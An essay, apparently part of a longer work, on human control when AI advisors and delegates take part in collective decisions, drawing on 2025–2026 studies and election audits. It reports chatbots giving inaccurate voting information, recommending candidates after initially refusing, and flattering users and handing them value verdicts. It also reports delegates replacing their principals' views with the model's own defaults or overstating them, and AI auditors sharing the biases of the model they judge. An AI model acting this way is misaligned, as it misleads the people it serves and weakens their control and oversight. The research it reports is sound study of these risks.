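When several people share a decision, what each one tells her AI delegate affects the outcome for everyone. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model two people, Alice and Bob, who each have an AI representative and choose only how much to tell it. The representative expresses a weighted average of its principal's real preference and a default assumption about what people in general want. The more she reveals, the more weight her preference gets. The group's decision is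 the average of what the two representatives express. Each person wants a decision close to her own preference, but explaining that preference takes effort.

One can work out a simple case using the cost function from their simulations. Alice and Bob both want a result 3 units above the default. Each reveals only two-thirds of that distance, because each can rely partly on the other. Both representatives ask for 2, so the decision is 2, although both people wanted 3. If Bob instead wants a result 3 units below the default, each fears that the other will pull the decision away from what they want, so each reveals eight-ninths of the distance. The representatives' errors cancel out and the decision is 0, the same midpoint Alice and Bob would have reached in person.

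Chen and colleagues prove in general that people with conflicting preferences reveal more than people with aligned ones, and that nobody reveals everything. The second result depends heavily on their assumption that telling the representative everything would take infinite effort. The free-riding requires only that telling takes some effort and that others share the benefit. In their model, the two members' combined distance from what they want is never smaller than with direct participation, though one member, usually the one with milder views, can end up closer to what she wants.

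Representatives may still be worth having. When Alice and Bob agree, each loses 1 because the decision misses their shared wish, and about 1.1 through the effort of explaining. If each would lose more than about 2.1 by taking part in person, both are better off with representatives. The nurse who works nights could easily be in this position. We would need measurements to know how far real AI delegates depart from their principals' wishes, but the model gives a reason to expect a gap even when a delegate faithfully uses everything its principal told it.

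The most troubling case for control is one in which nobody is very unhappy. Suppose Alice and Bob both want a result half a unit above the default. The gap is too small for either to bother explaining what they want, so both representatives express the default, which becomes the decision. If both come to want a result 0.9 above the default, they still stay silent and the decision does not change. If the company that runs the representatives raises the default by 0.2, the decision rises by 0.2. Alice and Bob could each pull the decision their way by speaking up, so they have not lost all control in Ingham's sense. But a small change to the default by the company has its full effect on the decision, even when an equally small change in what Alice and Bob want has none.

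### Where AI departs from the models

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the classic theories of decision rights mostly predate modern AI and do not cover organizations where one decision-maker is an adaptive model. The theories' advice often depends on facts about the agent that people do not know about an AI system.

The council could compare advice with delegation because it knew that the officer wanted the bus six minutes later. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda but may still be misaligned with their users, and that future agents may act for many different parties whose objectives are unknown. The expected loss from delegating is the average of the squared bias, so a small chance of a large bias can raise it a lot. If an agent has a 90% chance of a bias of 0.1 and a 10% chance of a bias of 0.9,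 the expected loss is 0.090, which is high enough that the council should decide alone, even though the agent's bias is very likely small.

Advice can also become better than delegation when the direction of the expert's bias is unknown. Ottaviani considers an expert who is equally likely to be biased upwards or downwards by the same amount. The principal has no reason to correct most recommendations, so she can take them at face value and disregard only the extremes. With a bias of 0.1 either way, her loss is about 0.009 under advice and 0.010 under simple delegation. The difference is small, but it means she has no reason to give up the final decision.

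*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* proposes continually adjusting an AI system's authority as people learn about it. This should help with a bias that shows up in results. But it would not have exposed the first transport officer before the council changed its mind, because until then his results were as good as the responsive officer's.

The ranking also depends on the kind of decision. *Accept or Reject* shows that when an uninformed principal can only approve or turn down a project, advice and delegation produce the same outcome. The town's vote on free buses is more like this case than like the timetable. Delegating such a vote reduces the voter's control and may not make the decision more accurate, although it still saves the voter's time.

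These models of advice and delegation also assume that the agent has one principal, whereas a single AI model may serve most of a town. Suppose that in the vote on free buses, which 520 residents favour and 480 oppose, everyone uses a delegate that gets one vote in twenty wrong. If the errors are independent and go both ways, the expected result is 518 to 482, and the proposal almost always passes. If all the delegates run on one model that is biased against public spending and turns one in twenty of the yes votes into a no, the proposal fails by 494 to 506. Each resident's delegate is at least 95% reliable in both cases, so someone who judged the delegates one at a time would have no reason to prefer those with independent errors.

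Ottaviani points out that a principal who never questions advice has in effect delegated the decision. Her presence also changes what the adviser tells everyone. Suppose half the residents follow advice literally, the other half see through it, and the adviser cannot tell them apart. He exaggerates by 0.2, rather than the 0.1 he would choose if everyone were trusting, partly because the sceptics discount what he says. The sceptics work out the truth and lose nothing, but the trusting residents end up 0.2 from their ideal, and their loss is four times what it would be without the sceptics. In this model, teaching a few more people to be sceptical hurts those who remain trusting, although Ottaviani doubts that this would hold if choices had upper and lower limits. An AI advisor that can tell its users apart would not need to give both groups the same advice.

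Advice that changes what people want is the hardest thing to fit into these models. In the example, the council's ideal may shift, but never because of anything the officer says, since his messages carry only information about x. Suppose that over several meetings he persuades the councillors to care about late workers as much as he does, so that their ideal becomes x + 0.1. The bus leaves at the same time as it did when he had full authority, but the council's loss has fallen from 0.010 to zero, and by its own standards it now has a perfect delegate. The loss is zero whether he gave the councillors good reasons and left them wiser or simply wore them down, so telling the two cases apart would require looking at how his advice changed their minds.

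## Do people who ask an AI for advice still choose for themselves?

A voter who consults an AI advisor still decides how to vote, but the advice can steer her in at least four ways. If she asks a chatbot whether her town should make its buses free, it could give her a false figure for the cost. It could tell her only true things but leave out the cost, or present the plan as a tax rise rather than a transport policy. It could decide for her that helping poorer residents matters more than keeping taxes low. Or it could try to persuade her to take one side. Persuasion often relies on the other three, although a chatbot can also persuade with accurate facts and good arguments.

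The US midterm elections of November 2026 let researchers study such advice in ordinary use. Estimates of how many people sought it vary with the survey question. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), an audit by Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, cites figures from 8% of US adults (Pew Research) to 40% (the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center). Lebanon24's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صناديق الاقتراع الأميركية.. 36% استشاروه بشأن المرشحين* reports that the 40% covers anyone who used AI for at least one election task, and that only about 22% of respondents had much confidence in AI to give neutral information about candidates.

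NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* describes a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, and a retired council staffer in Wisconsin who had Google's Gemini draw up a table comparing two candidates for governor. A software executive in Nashville used chatbots only for local races and often checked one against another. Some users said they had few other ways to learn about local candidates because so much of the local press had disappeared. A voter who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) used to work out his choices from the local newspaper. He "felt a bit lazy" about using a chatbot and was not sure everything it told him was correct.

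### False facts

Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a non-profit that studies democracy, put real voters' questions to seven chatbots. NPR published its October results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Of the answers about how, when and where to vote, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% had errors that could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all topics, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained either a clear error or a misleading claim.

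Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting questions, Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, and ChatGPT one time in ten. For example, Claude gave voters in one Michigan district registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of its testing through an API, which lets software query a model directly, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that a separate check had found Claude's answers comparable through the API and the ordinary website. Anthropic's objection is reasonable in general, since Princeton CITP also warns that commercial chatbots differ substantially from the models researchers reach through an API. IFPG's check addresses the objection directly, but it was internal and so is weaker evidence than a published one.

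Other audits produced quite different totals. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the election answers in a study by Forum AI had at least one factual error. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 29% of answers were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and that 12% could have misled a voter in a way that mattered. The auditors asked different questions and counted different things as failures, so these figures don't show a trend. But ISD, like IFPG, found large differences between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, compared with 61% for Meta's Muse Spark, which twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

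How much false information reduces a voter's control depends on what it is about. A voter who has the wrong deadline may miss her chance to vote, while one who is wrong about what a candidate would do still decides how to vote but, like Ingham's deceived autocrat, has lost control of the result. As with AI delegates, an error that every voter receives does more harm than scattered errors.

### Selection and framing

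An answer without errors can still mislead if it leaves something out. A voter who never sees a candidate's name, for example, is unlikely to vote for that candidate. States United's *AI and Elections* found that chatbots had become more accurate and made no errors on some questions, but that they directed voters to official state websites less than half the time. The news site CyberScoop describes tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in which error rates had fallen to zero, but 88.9% of ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete.

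An AI's framing can matter even when its facts are right. Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* reports that Claude gave a lot of useful information about a California ballot measure on campaign finance but summarized it as a way to give candidates more funding choices. The reporter, who had covered the topic for years, thought the measure was really about the influence of big money in politics. Both descriptions could be true, but a voter worried about corruption might read Claude's and not realize that the measure was relevant to her concern.

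The reporter's description is a framing too, and a voter who relied on it alone would also have missed something. No summary of a ballot measure can mention everything, so people do not necessarily lose control when someone else chooses the emphasis. It matters more whether they can find out that other framings exist. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that AI companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how the models choose sources, which makes it hard to know what biases shape the answers.

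Princeton CITP tested whether what a chatbot emphasizes depends on who is asking. In the last days before the vote, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races asked the same questions from their own accounts, twice with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models then rated the answers on a seven-point scale from pro-Democratic to pro-Republican. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by about a tenth of a point. The difference seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, since their sources and tone hardly changed.

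This effect is small, and it does not push everyone in one direction. In a sense, the advice follows the voter's own views. But Batista worries that a chatbot will pick out things that reinforce what a person already thinks, making the person more confident without teaching them much. A voter in this position still holds her own opinion, but she has fewer chances to find out that it is mistaken.

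People outside the AI companies can also influence what an answer includes. NPR reports that campaigns now write material specifically for chatbots to find and repeat. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a policy institute, said that an answer about a candidate may just reflect "who worked hardest to get into it". IFPG found that chatbots generally used less trustworthy sources when voters asked about attacks on a candidate.

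### Value judgments

NPR asked five chatbots for voting recommendations while posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York. All five refused at first. But after two or three prompts, including one saying the voter was in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini listed candidates who matched the voter's stated politics. Claude told the liberal voter that it would not say whom to vote for, but then offered a "quick list" with one name for each race.

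Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* reports similar findings from a larger Yale University experiment. About 2,500 people who use chatbots at least weekly talked to one of four systems as they normally would, and 36% asked for help choosing a candidate. When participants did not share their views, only Grok recommended a candidate with some regularity, in 14% of conversations. After they shared their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%.

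Princeton CITP, by contrast, found outright recommendations in only 2 of 576 ChatGPT answers. Its *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers when the researchers repeated the test a week after the election, asking whom the user should have voted for. The Yale result probably differs because its participants could explain themselves over several turns, while the Princeton users sent fixed questions that might mention one priority, such as the cost of childcare. A test that stops at the first refusal therefore misses much of the advice that voters get.

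Some recommendations involve hardly any value judgment. If a voter cares only about late-night buses and one candidate has promised them, a chatbot that names him is reporting a fact. But if she also wants lower taxes, which his opponent has promised, a chatbot that names either candidate is deciding for her which promise matters more, when it could have asked her.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models with 3,000 simulated requests. It measured whether they ask clarifying questions, avoid manipulating the user's values, correct misinformation, leave important decisions to the user, encourage learning and keep social boundaries. Overall, the models' support for human agency was low to moderate. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation.

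In that last test, the simulated user must choose between an unusual value, such as a liking for palindromes, and an ordinary benefit, such as money. A model loses points if it steers the user towards the money. A good friend might do the same, so a low score is not strong evidence that a model would manipulate a voter. But the score may matter for voters with unusual priorities, such as someone who would choose a council based on a single bus route.

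Sharma and colleagues, whose definition of situational disempowerment appeared earlier, analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. AI classifiers rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They mostly measured this potential rather than actual distortion, because a transcript seldom shows what someone really values or goes on to do.

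Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about society and culture, and under 1% of those about software.

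Claude distorted users' beliefs far more often by agreeing too readily with what they already believed than by inventing things, which was rare. Distorted value judgments usually began when a user asked for a verdict, such as whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was abusive. Claude gave one, and the user seldom pushed back. Some of the verdicts were about public figures.

The researchers also looked at over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over that year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers could not determine why. More people were discussing risky subjects, but that doesn't fully explain the increase, because the rates rose within those subjects too. The kinds of users who leave ratings may also have changed.

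Users were more likely than average to give a thumbs-up to conversations with the potential to disempower them, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only where users had acted on the advice and regretted it, for instance after sending a message that Claude had written. A company that trains its models on such ratings could therefore unintentionally reward disempowering responses. But when Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's preference models, which score responses during training, to choose between responses, the number of disempowering responses changed little.

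These results come from one company's chatbot, and people may give high ratings because they enjoy agreement rather than because they want someone else to judge for them. Either way, users' satisfaction with an advisor is poor evidence that they still make their own judgments.

### Persuasion

Most chatbots in the midterms had no instructions to persuade anyone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied AIs that did. Its four experiments included 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader, then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

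| Persuader | Average shift beyond the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. Their coaching consisted of practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

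The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. David Rand, who studies persuasion at Cornell University, similarly told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the models persuade because they come up with factual claims and explain things clearly.

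Being persuaded by information doesn't have to reduce anyone's control. A resident who stops opposing free buses when she learns that they would cost very little has changed her mind for a good reason. But in these conversations, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false. Participants responded to how much evidence they seemed to be getting and could not tell how good it was. This was a problem with human persuaders too, but an AI can make far more claims in the same time.

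The effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a fourth experiment, which measured behaviour, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. Some months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

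Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether AI changes how people vote, and they caution that persuasion may work differently when more is at stake. They cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2025) in which conversations with AI shifted voters' preferences, and research by Potter and colleagues (2024) on how language models' political leanings influence voters. Their own participants were paid and talked for a median of 14 minutes, which a campaign would find hard to arrange. But people may return to a chatbot they like hundreds of times, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect.

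### When deferring is reasonable

People often defer to doctors and lawyers, and usually do better for it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the strongest case for treating some AI systems the same way. If a source is right more often than you are, you will usually get the most correct answers by adopting its view and setting your own reasons aside.

Suppose a resident answers 70% of yes-or-no questions about the council's finances correctly, an AI answers 95% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 32% of the questions, and the AI will be right in about nine out of ten of those disagreements. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, she loses most of the benefit of asking.

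Lange nevertheless rejects complete deference. Users may assume that a successful system has considered everything they know when it hasn't. A system that also shapes what they read can make its own failures hard to notice. If it gives a verdict without reasons, people who defer to it give up their own reasons and get none in return. He thinks they should treat the system's answer as a strong reason alongside their own and follow it by default. They should hold back if the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable, if it shows bias or recurring errors, if an equally reliable source disagrees, or if they know something relevant that it probably didn't consider.

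On this account, the nurse who works nights can sensibly rely on an accurate chatbot to learn which candidates support the late bus. The answer helps her vote for what she wants, so deferring to it adds to her control. She should be more careful about relying on a chatbot for registration deadlines if it gets one in three voting questions wrong. And if a chatbot tells her that lower taxes matter more than the late bus, she has no reason to defer to it, because it has no record of being right about what matters to her.

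But Lange's conditions require people to know how reliable their advisor is, and few voters will test a chatbot's answers before asking it about a council race. They depend on groups like IFPG to test it, much as the citizens Pettit describes depend on inspectorates and campaign groups to watch the government.

People might also choose advisors badly, by looking for someone who agrees with them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, found a more encouraging pattern. They measured the values of 121 people and showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for a presentation. Three AI advisors answered each one. For someone who cared more about friendship than achievement, one advisor recommended the party for the friend's sake, and another recommended it because it would strengthen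 the person's reputation. The third recommended staying home, on the grounds that friendships last longer when people don't overextend themselves.

Participants most often chose to ask an advisor like the third, which argued from their own values for the opposite decision. It got 40% of choices, compared with 31% for the advisor that matched both their values and their decision and 29% for the one that matched only their decision. They may have wanted to hear the best case against what they were inclined to do, although the study did not measure whether anyone reconsidered. This preference seems to conflict with Claude's users giving a thumbs-up to flattering conversations. But Park's participants saw all three answers side by side, while a chatbot's user normally sees only one and is unlikely to notice if it leaves out an objection.

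The preference for such an advisor disappeared when participants chose advisors for new tasks. Participants also treated giving up a decision as a bigger step than asking for an opinion. They refused all three advisors in 12% of cases when they would only consult one, in 27% when it would draft a message for them, and in 38% when it would act for them. These were personal dilemmas and hypothetical tasks, so the figures may not carry over to politics.

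### Could a few models dominate public opinion?

Influence over individual voters adds up if most of them ask the same few models. Nothing in the midterms comes close to dominating control over opinion, the power to determine what the public wants. In the vote on free buses, 21 of the 520 supporters would have to change sides for the proposal to fail. If people who ask an AI are divided like everyone else, and 8% of the town asks one, as in Pew's survey, about half of the supporters who ask would have to switch. If 40% of the town asks, only about one in ten of those supporters would have to.

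A company could decide many votes without having dominating control. Suppose it could move 30 of the town's 1,000 voters in either direction. It could reverse any result in which the winning side would otherwise have had fewer than 530 votes, but it could not get the town to close a school that 900 residents wanted to keep. Residents would still have lost control of their closest votes, which are often on the issues they argue about most.

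AI companies would keep this power even if every campaign had the same AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides of a contest depend on the most persuasive models, the companies that build them can influence the result by deciding which positions the models will argue for. The same technology could also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals, if it is cheap enough.

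Competition between AI companies offers some protection. The audits found that models differ in accuracy and in how readily they recommend candidates, so a voter who consults several may notice when one is wrong. In Marketplace, Rand advises people to ask a few models the same question and then ask about any differences. Batista told NPR that this is better than asking one model twice but that he had seen no evidence that it works. Comparing answers can't reveal problems that all the models share. For example, IFPG found that every chatbot it tested commonly cited betting markets when voters asked who was winning a race.

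Ingham's argument that competition protects the public requires rivals who want different things. AI companies have different owners and sometimes different politics, but they all want users. If users prefer advisors that agree with them, a company that challenges its users may lose them to competitors, so each company has a reason to provide agreement. People would then receive less and less advice that could change their minds, even though no company had planned this or controlled what they thought. This falls outside Ingham's definition of domination, as does the cultural drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe. But a town whose residents rarely hear good objections will find it harder to notice its mistakes, and therefore harder to steer itself.

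Political competition could weaken for a similar reason. A party can win votes by exposing what its rivals leave out, but only if it notices the omission. According to Sharma and colleagues, UK MPs already appear to use AI assistants to help write speeches. Suppose the council, the opposition and the voters all ask the same model about free buses, and its answers leave out that the money would come from the Sunday route. The opposition has no reason to raise the subject, and voters who check its leaflets with the same model will find nothing wrong.

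Auditors can supply some of the missing criticism, but they may depend on the same models. The Princeton audits used two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, which also makes ChatGPT, the chatbot under test. The judges could still detect that ChatGPT's answers changed with the user's memory setting, because they rated both versions by the same standard. They would be much less likely to detect a slant they shared with ChatGPT, since they would rate it as neutral.

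## Do AI delegates say and vote what their principals would?

Unlike an AI advisor, which leaves the vote to the voter, an AI delegate acts in her absence. The nurse who works nights wants free buses only if the late service continues. If the council also asks residents about closing a school, which she has never discussed with her delegate, the delegate might act on its own view. It might keep supporting free buses even if she has changed her mind since it last interviewed her. It might also exceed its mandate, for instance by promising her vote on the school to another resident in exchange for support on the late bus.

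### Would the group have decided the same?

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, define what makes a representative faithful. They think requiring it to say exactly what its principal would have said is too strict, because a difference in wording may not affect the decision. This requirement can also be too lenient if it is applied to each statement separately, because small errors can add up over several rounds of discussion.

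They therefore compare decisions. A representative is faithful if, for each participant, the expected value of the group's decision is the same as it would have been if the principal had taken part herself. The comparison covers a set of decision procedures, and the largest gap determines the score. A delegate that did poorly when a clerk simply counted votes would score badly, even if it did well in discussions where a mediator smoothed over its mistakes.

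To test the idea, Jarrett and colleagues used records of 1,662 discussions among 2,290 people in the UK. In each discussion, three to five people wrote opinions on a political question, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, the participants critiqued the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained language models to write the critiques in people's place. Each model received the person's opinion on the question and their opinions and critiques on other questions.

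One participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The smaller trained model's response only agreed with the draft, while the larger model's also repeated the warning, which is the kind of condition the nurse would want her delegate to remember.

Another AI model then predicted how much each participant would agree with the final statement. Predicted agreement was about the same with critiques written by trained models as with the real critiques, even when the models replaced everyone in the group. Models without this training did clearly worse. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that predicting people's agreement can't replace asking them, and they built the representatives for simulations rather than real decisions. The task was also fairly easy because the participants had already written their opinions on the question, while a delegate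 voting on a new topic would also have to infer its principal's opinion.

Under this definition, a delegate could misstate an unusual opinion and still count as faithful, because the group would have ignored the person as well. When the researchers replaced a single critique, even the weakest untrained model did only 13% worse than the ceiling on a measure of how well the final statement matched the original. When they replaced all the critiques, the gap was 30%. They think the gap was smaller for a single critique because the mediator tends to ignore unusual ones. Pettit, who thinks every citizen should have a share of influence, is unlikely to call this representation.

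The definition also takes people's preferences as given, although debate can change them. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked 746 people in the US to help divide budgets among AI safety priorities. Each person spoke for themselves in one discussion with four AI agents and had an agent speak for them in another. They also gave their views to a single AI, which wrote a third budget alone. People's own preferred budgets shifted by 15.4 percentage points on average when they spoke for themselves and by 13.9 when an agent spoke for them.

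The difference is small, and some of both shifts may be ordinary inconsistency, since no participants were asked their preference twice without a discussion in between. But these participants were also giving ratings while their agents talked. A nurse who is at work while her delegate debates could learn much less. The town might reach the same decision it would have reached with her there, but she would go into the next debate without having heard the arguments in this one.

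People also seem to value taking part for its own sake. Participants rated speaking for themselves at 7.6 out of 10, having an agent at 6.9, and the single AI at 6.1. They generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, and differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of the preference for speaking for themselves. One participant felt they had "no agency in the discussion". More accurate delegates may therefore do little to close the gap.

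### How well do digital twins predict people?

A delegate facing a new question has to predict what its principal thinks. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* tests such predictions with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 in the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. Six language models learned from the choices of half the volunteers and then predicted those of the other half, using details such as their age, education and political leaning. The best model was right 76.7% of the time and the next best 70.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

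A political party also represents people by bundling policies together, so the thesis compares the models with a rule that predicts voters will always choose their own candidate's proposals. When left-wing volunteers chose proposals from Lula's programme, every model was right at least 80% of the time, compared with 71% for the rule. The models also predicted choices between two proposals from the same candidate with 65% to 77% accuracy, while the rule cannot predict these choices at all. In this respect, a digital twin may represent a voter better than her party does.

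But the models were more accurate for left-wing and college-educated people. Some models also gave the same answer less than 70% of the time when the order of the two options was switched.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But adding more information about the person may help less than expected. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), digital twins built from rich personal data had an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins given only demographics and 0.629 for random answers. The personal data made the twins modestly better at capturing how people differ from each other, but their answers still varied less than people's did.

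Suppose the town let twins with 77% accuracy vote on free buses, which 520 residents favour and 480 oppose. About 230 twins would vote against their principals' wishes. If the errors were independent and equally common on both sides, the expected result would be 511 to 489 in favour, and the proposal would fail about one time in five. If the twins were right about only 70% of supporters but 80% of opponents, the expected result would be 460 to 540, and the proposal would almost certainly fail even though the twins' overall accuracy would still be about 75%.

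Twins are more useful for estimating what a whole group thinks from a small sample. In the Brazilian data, the choices of a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained around 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were with all 267. Adding a model's predictions for some of the missing volunteers raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points. A council could use such estimates to decide what to ask residents, which would be much less risky than letting twins vote.

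The thesis also builds twins of Swiss political parties from their lawmakers' records. The twins' statements often covered more of a party's internal viewpoints than its official communications did, mainly for left-wing and centre parties. Parties usually want to look united in public, so their official communications are fairly easy to improve on in this respect.

The case for letting AI delegates vote is stronger where people rarely vote. Small investors often own shares through mutual funds, whose managers cast the votes. Some funds now let investors choose a general voting policy, but only 2% of eligible investors joined a pilot by the fund company Vanguard. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each investor an AI representative that learns from her stated preferences. The representative would estimate how likely she is to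 support each proposal, and the fund would weight that estimate by the size of her investment.

For example, suppose three investors hold 60%, 30% and 10% of a fund, and their representatives estimate that they would support a proposal with probabilities of 0.55, 0.2 and 0.9. The weighted total is 0.33 + 0.06 + 0.09, or 0.48, so a fund that follows the majority would vote no. The scheme also allows the fund to round each probability to a yes or no before adding them up, in which case it would count 70% in favour and vote yes. The result depends on how the fund treats the largest investor, whose vote the model can barely predict.

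Fulay and colleagues accept that relying on AI representatives could lead to gradual disempowerment, with people losing influence and understanding, but argue that small investors have so little influence now that representatives might increase it. This is plausible, because the alternative is a fund manager who seldom knows what these investors want. But citizens who already vote might not gain from the same arrangement.

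### Filling silence

*Habermolt* offers evidence from delegates that real people use. By May 2026, its platform had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions. Each agent keeps notes from its interviews with its user in a text file called its memory. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through the open deliberations, joins those it thinks its notes cover well enough, and writes an opinion on the user's behalf. The user doesn't need to know that the deliberation exists. She can also send the agent to a particular deliberation, and it interviews her about the topic first.

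The researchers measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users ran on their own software, presumably with a wider range of models, averaged 0.747, so the similarity was probably not specific to one model.

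Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. If anything, their opinions were slightly more alike. This fits the finding that twins with rich personal data did only slightly better than those with only demographics. *Habermolt* suggests the model's own leanings on a topic may be replacing what the agent knows about its user.

The evidence for this is indirect. Only 33 opinions came after a topic interview, and people who send their agent to a particular debate may already have had more distinctive views. Users of a small platform may also in fact agree with one another. To settle this, someone would have to ask users what they think before showing them what their agent wrote.

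The platform tries to prevent invented opinions by instructing agents to say that they have no clear position if the notes give no clear signal. But it also instructs them to open with a clear claim and not to hedge or present both sides, which may lead an agent that knows a little about its user to overstate the user's views. Some users who corrected their agents toned down absolute statements, for example by changing "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure". Others added a position that the agent had left out.

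An AI delegate has more room to apply its own views if it acts as a trustee in Pitkin's sense, judging what is good for its principal. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared this role with that of a strict delegate, using 100 invented American voters. As a strict delegate, a model predicted how each person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how much a yes or a no would benefit the person in the short and long term, then voted for the option with the larger weighted total. The researchers also asked each model for its own default position on every policy.

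On policies that divide experts, votes moved towards the model's default when the trustee gave most weight to the long term. The share of votes that matched the default rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o. Average support across the models for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The overall shift was largest for Republican and low-income profiles.

Trustees also moved closer to expert opinion where experts mostly agree. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for instance, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But on all of these issues, the models' defaults already matched expert opinion. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the trustees worked out what was good for each voter or just repeated the models' defaults. The voters were also invented, so none of them could object that a vote went against her interests.

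When a principal has said nothing about an issue, a council could much more simply let the delegate abstain. The nurse's delegate would then not vote on the school until she had said something about it. She would lose some influence, but she might notice the abstention and tell the delegate what she thinks. If the delegate voted confidently instead, she would have less reason to look into it.

### Agreement among delegates

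On the *Habermolt* platform, agents also write candidate statements of the group's position. Each agent ranks all the statements, and the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares them in pairs, determines the winner. The researchers compared this procedure with nine others on ten deliberations, looking for statements that agents would recognize as their own and that a policymaker could act on.

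Two AI judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, scored the results. To measure representativeness, a judge read each agent's notes and opinion and decided whether the statement fit them better than a baseline that a single AI had written from all the opinions. It rated actionability from 1 (a bare principle) to 5 (a drafted policy).

| How the statement came about | Preferred to the baseline (OpenAI judge / Anthropic judge) | Actionability (OpenAI judge / Anthropic judge) |
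|---|---|---|
| Single AI, baseline | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| Single AI, told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Agents write and rank | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |

*Habermolt* concludes that there is a tradeoff between being representative and being specific, because a statement close to everyone's view tends to be vague, while one that names a deadline or an official will lose some supporters. This makes sense, but the size of the tradeoff depends heavily on which model judges the statements. OpenAI's model rated specific statements as much less representative, while Anthropic's rated them as only slightly less so.

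Neither judge asked a human user, so a statement could score well by matching what the agents had written. If the agents had given the same default opinion wherever their users had said nothing, the statement could still score well, although the vote would be accurately combining opinions that nobody held.

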